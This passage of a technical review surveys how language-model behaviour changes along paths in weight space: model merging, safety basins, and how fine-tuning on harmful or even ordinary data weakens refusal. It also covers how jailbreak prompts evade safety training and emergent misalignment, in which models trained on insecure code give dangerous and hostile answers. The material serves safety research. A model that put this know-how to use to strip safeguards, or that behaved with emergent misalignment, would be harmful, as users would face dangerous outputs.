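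Yin and colleagues report that the cliff appears on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, although the closing template is the same. This is a weak control because the score for a harmless request is already low and cannot fall much. A better control would compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. If the score dropped at the template in both groups, the part of the drop common to both would be an effect of the template.

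Even a real drop in refusal over a few tokens wouldn't show that activation space has a steep boundary. The curve shows the change per token, but steepness is the change per unit of distance, and the activations at the last word of the thinking and at the closing marker may be far apart. The probe's logistic function can also make a gradual decline look abrupt. If w·h + b falls steadily from 8 to −1, the refusal score stays above 99% until the sum reaches 5, then falls to 27% by the time the sum reaches −1.

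A researcher could measure steepness directly at the closing template, because its tokens are identical in every trace. The experiment would blend the activations at these tokens, in small steps, between two traces for the same prompt, one that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance. Sampling many answers at each step would give the transition width for actual refusals. A narrow width would fit the idea that refusal and compliance occupy separate basins.

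## Interpolating between the weights of two models

The interpolation formula from the first section also works on weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models with the same architecture, the mixed model has weights

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

where the mixing weight λ is the share of the second model. This is the simplest kind of model merging, which developers use to combine the skills of several models without further training. Steering and prompt changes leave the weights alone, but each step along this path produces a new model, which may behave differently on every prompt.

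### Curved and straight paths

Training moves a network through weight space until the loss is low, and the places where it ends are called modes. In 2018, two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, independently found that modes are usually connected, a property called mode connectivity. Researchers had previously pictured them as separate valleys. The two groups took image classifiers trained from different random weights and found curved paths between them along which the loss stayed low, although it rose steeply along the straight line.

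In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues studied when loss also stays low along the straight line between two networks' weights. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained both copies on the same data in different random orders. In larger image classifiers, the loss along the line was high if the copies had split at the very start, but stayed low if they had split after a short period of shared training.

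The loss barrier measures how much worse the path gets than its ends. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, compare the highest loss on the path with the loss of the worse endpoint:

barrier = max L(θ(λ)) − max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B))

The first maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. (This is not the Yang team that wrote *First Token Matters*.)

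A shared starting point matters because a network can compute the same function with its internal units in a different order. Suppose network A has one unit that computes max(x, 0) and another that computes max(y, 0), and outputs the first minus the second. Network B has the same units in the opposite order and outputs the second minus the first, so it gives the same output as A for every input. If we average their weights, both units compute max((x + y)/2, 0) and the output weights cancel, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Two models that start from the same trained network usually keep their units in the same order, which avoids this problem.

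### Why low loss doesn't make behavior gradual

Linear mode connectivity limits how high the loss of the interpolated models can be, but it does not limit how fast their behavior can change, because loss is an average over many tokens and a behavior may depend on one of them.

Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token reply determines whether the model reasons before answering, and the probability of the reasoning token rises from 1% to 99% between two nearby values of λ. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.01. If the loss on the other 999 tokens stays the same, the average loss falls by less than 0.005. A plot of the average loss would look flat even though the model went from almost never reasoning to almost always reasoning.

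### Two studies with gradual changes

In an early study of language models, *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found mostly gradual changes in style. They trained pairs of opposite models from Llama 2 7B, such as a polite one and an impolite one. They used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of changes to add to them. They then mixed the two sets of changes in each pair and used classifiers to score the stories the mixed models generated.

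The scores for politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly with λ. Those for positive sentiment and humor also rose smoothly but leveled off at one or both ends. The leveling off may come from the classifiers, whose scores pass through a logistic function, which flattens them near 0 and 1. Each score is also an average over three continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, which could hide abrupt changes on individual prompts.

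The researchers also extended the lines beyond the two trained models. The trends mostly continued until λ reached about −1 in one direction and 2 in the other. Past those points, the scores became erratic and perplexity (e raised to the average loss on a text) increased sharply.

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, found smooth paths between base models and their post-trained versions, which have had further training to follow instructions or reason. They mainly tested 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but also smaller "students", made by removing about half of a model's layers and training the rest to imitate the original. There was no sharp loss barrier between the full-size models or between the students, and the students' accuracy on generated answers also changed smoothly.

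The loss rose toward the post-trained end when the researchers measured it on the Pile, a collection of general text that suits base models better. The highest loss is at an endpoint, so this is not a barrier. The accuracy result is more relevant to behavior, but the study generally reports accuracy averaged over several benchmarks, which could hide jumps on individual ones.

### Mixing a direct-answer model with a reasoning model

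*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mixed models that answer directly with models that first reason at length, and results on different tests jumped at different points. The study used two pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, and λ was the share of the reasoning model. The tests were three sets of math competition problems (AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25, from easiest to hardest), a set of graduate-level science questions and a creative writing benchmark.

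The researchers had two reasons to expect a barrier. First, the length of the difference between the two models' weights was 7.9% of the length of the direct model's weights for the smaller pair and 3.8% for the larger, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs that others had merged successfully. Second, the models lost nearly all ability to use language when the researchers randomly dropped half of the difference's entries and doubled the rest.

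In that test, each entry d of the original difference becomes either 0 or 2d, so the weights move away from an intact model by exactly the length of that difference. Moving the same distance along the straight line between the two models did not cause the same damage. The loss seems to stay low along this line and rise steeply away from it.

Accuracy and reply length both changed slowly at low values of λ, then rose quickly, typically between 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers examined this stretch in steps of 0.01 and ran each setting 20 times. These were the results for the 30-billion-parameter pair:

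| Test | Where accuracy rose |
|---|---|
| AIME24 | Mostly between λ = 0.60 and 0.63 |
| AIME25 | Mostly between 0.61 and 0.65 |
| HMMT25 | From about 0.69 |

On AIME24, most of the gain therefore came within 3% of the path. A logistic curve that rose from 10% to 90% of the gain within that stretch would have a steepness k of about 150. The larger models are mixtures of experts, so small changes in the weights could also change which experts run. But that can't be the only cause of the abrupt change, because the 4-billion-parameter models don't route between experts and followed a similar pattern.

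Lan and colleagues compare these results with emergent abilities, which also appear later in training for harder tasks. They suggest that a mixed model resembles a checkpoint from partway through the training that turns the direct model into the reasoning model. This would explain why some mixtures, such as those at λ = 0.8 for the smaller pair and 0.7 for the larger, were more accurate than the reasoning model while writing shorter replies. The last part of training may have made replies longer without making them more accurate on these tests, and merging would partly undo that training.

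The analogy is plausible but untested, since the study didn't compare the mixtures with real checkpoints. The study acknowledges that Qwen's developers trained the models differently and that the idea has no rigorous mathematical basis. Pass/fail scoring could also explain why scores on harder tests improve later, because a problem that takes 50 correct steps requires higher accuracy per step than one that takes 10. But it can't explain why reply length changed over the same stretch.

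### The claim that the loss stays bounded

Yang and colleagues describe the same kind of mixing as smooth and predictable. They argue that for every λ, the loss of the mixture is at most

max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B)) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Their reasoning is that both models descend from one pretrained model, that fine-tuning keeps them in the same low-loss basin, and that a straight line between two points in the basin stays inside it.

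The last step holds only if the basin is roughly convex, which the proof assumes. A curved valley can be connected even though a straight line between its ends leaves it. The claim that fine-tuned models share a basin comes from Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020). Yang and colleagues cite it as a theorem, but it was an experimental finding about image classifiers. Yang and colleagues also point out that the two models' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence for a shared basin, because most of each model's weights come from the shared starting point, and two vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of their length.

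Even if the bound is correct, it is compatible with the jump that Lan and colleagues found, because it applies to average loss, which can stay nearly constant as the model starts to reason. Neither study plots the loss along the path. Lan and colleagues infer from the benchmark scores that it stays low.

The results of Yang and colleagues also show a fast change. They used the same pair of 4-billion-parameter models and tested on five sets of math problems, from grade-school exercises to AIME.

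| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a thinking section, all tests | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Average accuracy, all tests | 78.4% | 81.0% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy, AIME24 | 61.7% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Tokens per reply, AIME24 | 8,938 | 9,708 | 9,321 | 13,993 | 19,241 |

The share of replies with a thinking section went from none to all between λ = 0.3 and 0.7, while average accuracy rose by about the same amount at each step. The transition width for the thinking section is therefore at most 0.4, but the steps are too coarse to show whether it is much narrower. Reply length on AIME24 changed at a higher λ. At λ = 0.5, AIME24 replies were hardly longer on average than the direct model's, although half of them had a thinking section. So two behaviors on the same path can have different thresholds.

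The threshold for thinking also depends on the question. For a second pair of models, with 7 billion parameters each, the mixture at λ = 0.5 wrote a thinking section for 71% of the grade-school problems and none of the AIME problems.

The paper's proof that accuracy rises steadily with λ doesn't rule out such jumps, because its assumptions already exclude them. It assumes that the reasoning model is at least as likely as the direct model to solve each problem, and it limits how fast accuracy can depart from a straight line between the endpoints. Together, these assumptions mean that average accuracy can never rise at more than twice its overall rate between the endpoints. For the pair in the table, that limit is 19.6 percentage points per unit of λ, but average accuracy rose at about 22 points per unit between 0.3 and 0.7 and then fell.

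The paper also shows that the last layer's activations differ by at most C·|λ − λ′| between the mixtures at λ and λ′. This guarantees continuity, but C includes the product of the largest possible amplifications in each layer. If each of 30 layers can double a difference, that product is about a billion, so the bound allows extremely steep changes.

### When averaging destroys the model

A shared starting point doesn't always prevent a barrier. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, studied merges that perform far worse than the base model. For each specialist model, they subtracted the base model's weights from its own, which gives a task vector. They then added the average task vector to the base model:

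merged weights = base weights + c·(average task vector)

Here c is the scaling coefficient, so c = 0 gives the base model and c = 1 applies the full average. The main test merged two models made from Qwen2.5-7B, one specialized for math and the other for coding. The researchers changed only the feed-forward weights and scaled the longer task vector down to the length of the shorter one.

| c | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
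|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 68.1% | 63.4% | 49.5% | 35.1% | 28.8% |
| Grade-school math problems (GSM8K) | 83.8% | 69.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 56.7% | 33.5% | 13.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

The merged model fails first on tasks that require it to write its own answer. The six-benchmark average falls more slowly because five of the six are multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. In a separate coding evaluation, the merged model produced output such as runs of zeros, empty code blocks and a jumble of languages.

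Perplexity rose from 8.6 for the base model to 46.7 at c = 0.5, 961 at 0.7 and about 460,000 at 1. The rise looks so steep partly because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which rose from about 2.2 to 3.8, 6.9 and 13.0.

The collapse is severe but not especially abrupt. Using linear interpolation between the GSM8K scores, the score falls from 90% to 10% of the base model's over about 0.46 of the range of c. In contrast, the mixtures of direct and reasoning models change behavior abruptly and show no sign of collapse.

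Lee and colleagues also compared 22 merges from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning that perplexity exceeded 100 or the benchmark average fell more than 10 points below the base model's. The other 15 stayed within a point of the base model or improved on it. The gap between the two groups doesn't show an abrupt drop along any single path, because the merges used different sets of models, each at one value of c. The sweep above does include an intermediate result, an average almost 5 points below the base model's at c = 0.3.

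To predict which merges will fail, the researchers compute a score:

c·√(I/K)

K is the number of specialists, and I, the interference, is the average variance of their weight changes. If the differences between specialists behave like random noise, this score estimates the size of the disturbance that the merge adds to each weight. A threshold on the score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them, and 12 of the predictions were correct. Thirteen of those 14 merges are among the 22.

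However, disagreement between the specialists may not be what makes a merge destructive. The average size of the weight changes correctly separated all 22 merges into destructive and non-destructive, even though it includes the changes on which the specialists agree. The share of the changes that cancel out tended to be lower in destructive merges, the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement were the cause.

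A training experiment supports the idea that the distance between the two models matters. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese text and another on medical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model scored 55.4%, close to the base model's 56.1%. After roughly another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, both copies had improved in their own fields, but the merged model scored only 35.8%.

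These results contradict the general claim that models with a common ancestor have linear mode connectivity. Near the midpoint between the math and coding specialists, perplexity was about a million and the benchmark average was 30.0%, although the specialists scored 61.5% and 64.8%. The shared base makes up most of the weights here too, so similarity between the full weight vectors is a poor guide to connectivity. Distance alone can't explain the results either, given how far apart the direct and reasoning models are, so the shape of the loss around the path must also matter.

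The proposed repair, PRISM, keeps only the largest 0.1% of the averaged changes and shrinks them. At c = 0.5, it restored the six-benchmark average for the math and coding merge to 67.8%. However, shrinking all the changes equally to the same total length gave 68.1%, so avoiding collapse seems to depend mostly on staying close to the base model. PRISM did better than equal shrinking on programming tasks, scoring 65.9% against 62.2% on one test.

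### Safety along these paths

None of these merging studies measured how often the merged models refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues warn that merging could remove fragile safety training and that merged models need separate safety tests. The risk may be greatest where a merged model begins to reason, because the reasoning trace can affect whether the model refuses. A developer who tests refusals at λ = 0.60 could then deploy a model at λ = 0.63 that reasons much more often.

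In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input pairs a task with an object, such as "design a bomb" or "design a cycle". They also compared Llama models before and after chat training. They conclude that safety training makes small changes to the feed-forward weights, and that these changes push unsafe inputs toward the null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Safe and unsafe inputs then form separate clusters.

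An idealized version of this mechanism gives a prediction for the path between the two models. Let W be a weight matrix before safety training, D the change that training makes, and x the activation for an unsafe input. If the trained matrix cancels the input completely, then (W + D)x = 0, so Dx = −Wx. At mixing weight λ, the output is

(W + λD)x = (1 − λ)Wx

The unsafe signal therefore decreases linearly as λ rises. The refusal rate could still change abruptly if later layers turn this steady decrease into a steep one.

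The prediction is different for jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produce activations similar to those of safe inputs, so they don't trigger the change that safety training made. In the idealized version, Dx is then close to zero and the output stays near Wx for every λ, so moving further toward the safety-trained model, or even beyond it, would do little to stop such a prompt.

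## How far an aligned model's weights can move before refusal fails

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of chat models in random directions and measured refusal. The models kept refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance, then stopped within a short further distance. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusal survives the safety basin. The merging studies in the last section didn't measure refusal, so they can't show whether it declines gradually or abruptly as the weights change.

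### Flat floor, steep walls

Their curves plot

f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

where θ is the model's weights, d is a direction in weight space and α is how far the weights move along it. S is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, so a low value means a safe model.

The researchers made each direction by drawing a random number from a normal distribution for each weight. They then rescaled each layer's numbers to have the same norm as that layer's weights, so at α = 0.1 every layer moves by 10% of its own norm. Without the rescaling, the same α could change a layer with small weights proportionally far more than a layer with large weights, and curves from different models wouldn't be comparable.

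The experiments tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) on 80 harmful requests. Each curve was low and flat around α = 0 and rose steeply on both sides. This basin was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Peng and colleagues compare the walls to a step function, but they tested only 20 steps per curve. Over a range from −0.5 to 0.5, the points are about 0.05 apart, so a vertical wall and one 0.05 wide would look the same. The decoding was also effectively greedy, which makes refusal of each request fail at a single point. Still, the curves are averages over 80 requests, and they would have risen gradually if refusal had failed at widely different distances. Refusal must therefore fail at about the same distance for most requests.

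Some of the sharp rise in measured attack success may come from gibberish, because the test counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. In Llama 2, the text stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4 in either direction, so gibberish can't explain failures closer to the original weights. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple math problem and also gave advice on spreading computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to help with viruses but couldn't solve the math problem. Basins also appeared in two other checks, with a different safety classifier and a different set of requests.

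The researchers also measured the attack success rate along the straight line in weight space from the base version of Llama 2 7B to its chat version. The rate was much lower at the chat end and stayed level for some distance around the chat model. This level stretch surprised them because other work had shown that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training, which suggested that small changes to the chat model's weights might sharply raise the rate.

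The basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Removing the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered an early Mistral model's score on the measure described next from 74 to 21. For jailbreak prompts, the aligned model may not be at the bottom of the basin. Four of six such prompts worked on the original Llama 2, but some small random changes to its weights made the attacks much less successful.

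### What the VISAGE score measures

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in one number, called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S(α)) for α between −0.5 and 0.5, leaving out points where S(α) = 100

S is in percent here, and the final score averages three random directions. Llama 2 7B scored 85.

Because VISAGE leaves out the points of total failure, it can give the same score to basins of different widths. Suppose one model refuses everything within 0.3 of its original weights and nothing beyond, while another does the same with a limit of 0.1. Both score 100, but they would score 60 and 20 if the average included every point. VISAGE as defined therefore measures how deep a basin is, and Peng and colleagues suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

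The VISAGE score is meant to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that it does. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, and Vicuna, which has a lower VISAGE score, complied with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. With only two models, a random score would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

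### Whether the shape is special to safety

Scores on three subjects from the MMLU knowledge test changed more gradually than refusal along the same kind of path. Peng and colleagues conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, dispute this. They found basins for math, coding and general knowledge too, and attribute the difference to scoring. They say the earlier study scored capability from the probabilities of given answers, while they had the model write an answer and marked it right or wrong. When they switched to a probability-based score, their own curve became smooth.

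The contrast between safety and capability may therefore come largely from pass/fail scoring. The steep walls of the safety basin may have the same cause, because refusal is also scored as yes or no on a greedily decoded reply. Plotting the log-odds of refusal against α would show how much of the steepness comes from the network rather than the scoring.

Chen and colleagues reply that the plateau is more than a threshold effect, because the wording of answers often changes inside the basin while the answers stay correct. Their raw figures show that performance sometimes falls gradually at the basin's edge. As they added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, to 0.54 at 0.0045 and to zero at 0.006.

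### From basin size to a guarantee

Chen and colleagues also turn the size of a basin into a guarantee about fine-tuning. Suppose a developer adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight before the model answers. Let p be the average safety score of this noisy model, where 1 means that every reply is safe. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance D, the noisy version of the fine-tuned model has an average score of at least

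Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ converts a point on a standard normal curve into the share of the curve below it. The guarantee holds for any training data, because noise blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe weights, and a blurred boundary can't be steeper than the noise allows. It covers only the noisy model. The fine-tuned model without noise could still be unsafe.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score then falls to 50% at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. Their own estimate of the guaranteed region is 0.01. (The paper isn't consistent about the noise level, which it gives as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.)

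Real fine-tuning goes much farther than that:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Edge of the guaranteed region | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Going back to the base model | 26 |
| The developer's long-context version | 152 |
| Edge of the basin in random directions | 251 |

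Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. But the table also shows that a distance below 251 doesn't guarantee safety. The base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, is only 26 away. Training on the harmful examples moved the weights by less than a thousandth of the basin's radius, and safety collapses quickly in that direction.

### Why random directions overstate the distance to the nearest wall

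The gap between 0.01 and 251 follows from geometry. Suppose that refusal depends on a single direction in weight space and fails once the weights have moved 0.003 along it. A random step in n dimensions is spread over all of them, so only about 1/√n of its length lies along any one direction. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion weights, and the square root of 7 billion is about 83,700. A random step therefore typically has to have a length of about 83,700 × 0.003, or 251, to move the weights 0.003 along the direction that controls refusal.

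The figure of 251 also arises this way, as the total length of noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights. A model can therefore keep refusing after large changes to its weights in random directions, yet stop refusing after a very small change in a particular direction.

Testing more random directions doesn't help much, because the dangerous ones are so rare that a sample would almost never include one. Chen and colleagues sampled enough directions to say with 99% confidence that safety is unchanged in over 90% of all directions at a certain noise level. Fine-tuning, however, follows the gradient of its training loss rather than a random direction, so if the training data reward compliance with harmful requests, it moves the weights toward compliance.

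When the researchers instead moved the weights in the most damaging direction they could find, every capability they tested collapsed at the smallest distance plotted. Steering vectors have a similar problem in activation space, where a small, sharp component can cause much of the damage.

### A basin with a long axis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two directions that matter more in practice. (This team is different from the two Yang teams in the last two sections.) The first is the alignment direction, which is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. The second is the direction the weights move during fine-tuning on harmful examples. The table shows how far, in relative terms, each model could move before it became unsafe.

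| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin, which runs along the alignment direction. It can't extend equally far both ways, because moving backward leads to the base model. Their measure records only the largest safe distance, not the direction of movement.

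Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the training loss for any part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction:

loss = task loss + λ·‖perpendicular part of the change‖²

AsFT adds a penalty during fine-tuning, with its strength set by λ. In tests, Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned to classify news stories, using training sets in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 21.5% of harmful requests on average. AsFT reduced this to 4.1% without lowering accuracy on the news task, while a method that limits how far the weights drift overall reduced it to 14.5%.

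The researchers also report that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. This is weaker evidence than the distances in the table, because almost any two unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular.

### The walls move during training

Fine-tuning also changes the basin, which we have so far treated as a fixed region around one model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found this with harmless data in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of 3,000 ordinary instructions, each chosen in a different way. One set contained the instructions with the largest gradients, meaning those that change the weights most in a training step.

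| Training examples | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

All three copies remained fairly safe, but they had less margin for the next round of training. The examples with the largest gradients were often questions with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's tendency to write at length. Limiting the size of each update wasn't enough to prevent the damage, so the choice of examples seems to matter in itself.

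Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model throughout training. This widened its basin, and the model later lost less of its general language ability during fine-tuning. They measured that ability by how well the model predicted ordinary text, and didn't test refusal.

### How curvature can bend a harmless path

Training on harmless data can weaken refusal. This is hard to explain if only a few directions in weight space matter for safety, because an unrelated task should almost never push the weights along them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the weights avoid these directions only at the start of training, and that their path then curves and can lead into them.

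A made-up model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let x be a weight that matters for the new task and y one that matters for safety. Both start at zero, and the training loss is

L = −x − c·x·y

Gradient descent increases x at the rate 1 + c·y and y at the rate c·x. At the first moment x is zero, so y doesn't move at all, and an analysis of the initial gradient would call the task safe. But x soon grows to about t, where t is the training time. That makes it worthwhile to increase y as well, and y grows to about c·t²/2. If the damage to safety is ½·h·y², where h measures how sensitive safety is to y, it comes to

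damage ≈ h·c²·t⁴/8

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions. Safety must depend mainly on a few highly sensitive directions, the first gradient must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the training loss must bend the path toward them. For short training times, the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. If the first gradient already points partly along a sensitive direction, the damage starts sooner and grows with the square of time.

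When damage grows as the fourth power of training time, doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues offer this growth as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden, though they describe the failure as smooth. The growth isn't very sudden by the standards of the earlier sections. A quantity that grows as t⁴ reaches 10% of its final value after 56% of the time and 90% after 97%, so its transition width is 0.41, about half that of a straight line. A sharper drop in refusal would need another cause, such as a basin wall or pass/fail scoring.

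Their experiments support some of the theory. To find the sensitive directions, they estimated the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the weights move in a given direction. A few directions dominated. But they used only 100 safe replies for the estimate, and a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 sensitive directions for any model.

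The researchers then scored how much the total weight change from each of seven training sets overlapped with the sensitive directions. In fully fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the score mostly separated the training sets that damaged safety from those that didn't, but it failed for low-rank adaptation. The score also can't be computed until fine-tuning is finished, and it doesn't show what moved the weights to where they ended up. They didn't measure the curvature term because doing so takes too much compute, so the part of the theory that distinguishes it from earlier accounts remains untested.

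### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for a few directions that safety depended on and nothing else used, but didn't find any. If such directions existed, developers could protect safety by blocking any movement along them.

They subtracted each base model's weights from its chat model's and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the chat models on math problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each update that lay along these directions. This made the math models better at math, and the harmful models more harmful, than keeping an equal share of the update along random directions. Any training seems to have a strong effect along the directions they found.

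In another test, 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were math problems. Removing the part of the update along the alignment directions reduced harmfulness but also math ability. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. In the chat models, the harmful update overlapped most with the math update, although one would expect it to overlap most with the alignment update it undoes.

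This is compatible with the curvature account, which requires safety to be sensitive to a few directions but doesn't require those directions to affect only safety. If other skills depend on the same directions, training on an unrelated task is even more likely to move the weights along them. Such overlap does count against defenses that delete part of an update on the assumption that this removes only the harm.

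The result is harder to reconcile with AsFT, in which movement along the alignment direction is supposed to be safe. Timing may explain the difference, because AsFT applies its penalty during training, so the model can learn the task in another way, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues remove parts of a finished update. The tasks also differ, and sorting news stories probably requires less change to a model than learning math does.

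### Jumps and hysteresis in preference training

Behavior can also change abruptly as a developer varies the settings used in training. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested this by varying β, a setting in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. In the usual derivation of DPO, however, β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a larger β should keep the model closer to it. This difference in interpretation does not affect whether behavior changes abruptly as β varies.

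The study trained fresh copies of three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β and scored them on 14 short test items. The score is the difference in log-probability between a right and a wrong answer, adjusted for length, so it avoids the pass/fail problem. In Mistral-7B, the average for three logic items was positive only in a narrow band:

| β | Logic score |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.33 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
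| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |

The sharp transition Pollanen describes could be mostly noise. Repeated runs at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so two runs with identical settings would often differ by as much as neighboring rows do. Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 showed no such transition. Llama 2's logic score stayed negative throughout, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly.

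Pollanen also reports hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as its current settings. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, the heating may be on or off at 19 degrees, depending on whether the room has been cooling or warming. In model training, hysteresis would mean that a developer can't undo the effect of a bad setting by changing it back.

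To test for it, Pollanen trained one set of Mistral models for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and a second set for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01. Over five pairs of runs, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second. Scores for following a required format were also lower in the second set, at −1.02 compared with −0.76.

However, the second set trained for twice as long. Pollanen finds its lower scores more striking because of the extra training, but that training could itself have lowered them. A third set with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would distinguish the two explanations. Some dependence on history is also unsurprising after only 200 steps, because a model that is still changing can still be affected by its earlier weights. None of the test items measured refusal, so the experiment shows at most that other abilities can behave this way.

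### The disputed transition in emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began giving dangerous advice and hostile answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then reproduced it with very small changes to a model and reported a sharp transition during training. Building on results of this kind, Springer and colleagues say a theory of alignment loss has to explain models that stay stable for several steps and then fail rapidly.

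*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) casts doubt on the transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the reverse order. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. The misbehavior itself did appear.

To look for a transition inside the model, they tracked the small set of weights they were training. At each step, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction back to the weights five steps earlier and the direction forward to the weights five steps later. This similarity is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse course, so a sudden turn appears as a spike.

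The signal spiked once, near step 200 of the first phase, and not in the later phases, even though the model's behavior changed in them too. Rao and colleagues conclude that the signal doesn't reliably accompany misalignment. However, the first phase is the closest match to the original experiment, so its spike could count as a partial replication. The study also covers only one model and mainly one dataset. Even a real turn in the weights wouldn't prove an abrupt change in behavior, because a path can turn sharply in a region where the output hardly changes.

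In the same study, 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to correct the misaligned model, and further risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Answer length doesn't explain the original misalignment, but the result shows that the effect of a superficial feature of the data can easily be mistaken for a sudden change in a model's values.

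Chen and colleagues propose that the safety basin explains emergent misalignment. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in the direction that training on insecure code would take them, refusal failed after a shorter distance than in the direction of secure code, while general knowledge survived equally far in both. But Rao and colleagues' misaligned model showed little sign of emergent misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests. It gave bad answers to harmless questions and responded to harmful ones much as before. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned while it still refuses harmful requests, so a narrow basin for refusal can't be the whole explanation.

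## What abrupt boundaries mean for steering, jailbreak robustness and monotone control

Developers can't test every setting of a control or every prompt, so they test some and make assumptions about the rest. Four assumptions are common:

- A small change in a control has a small effect.
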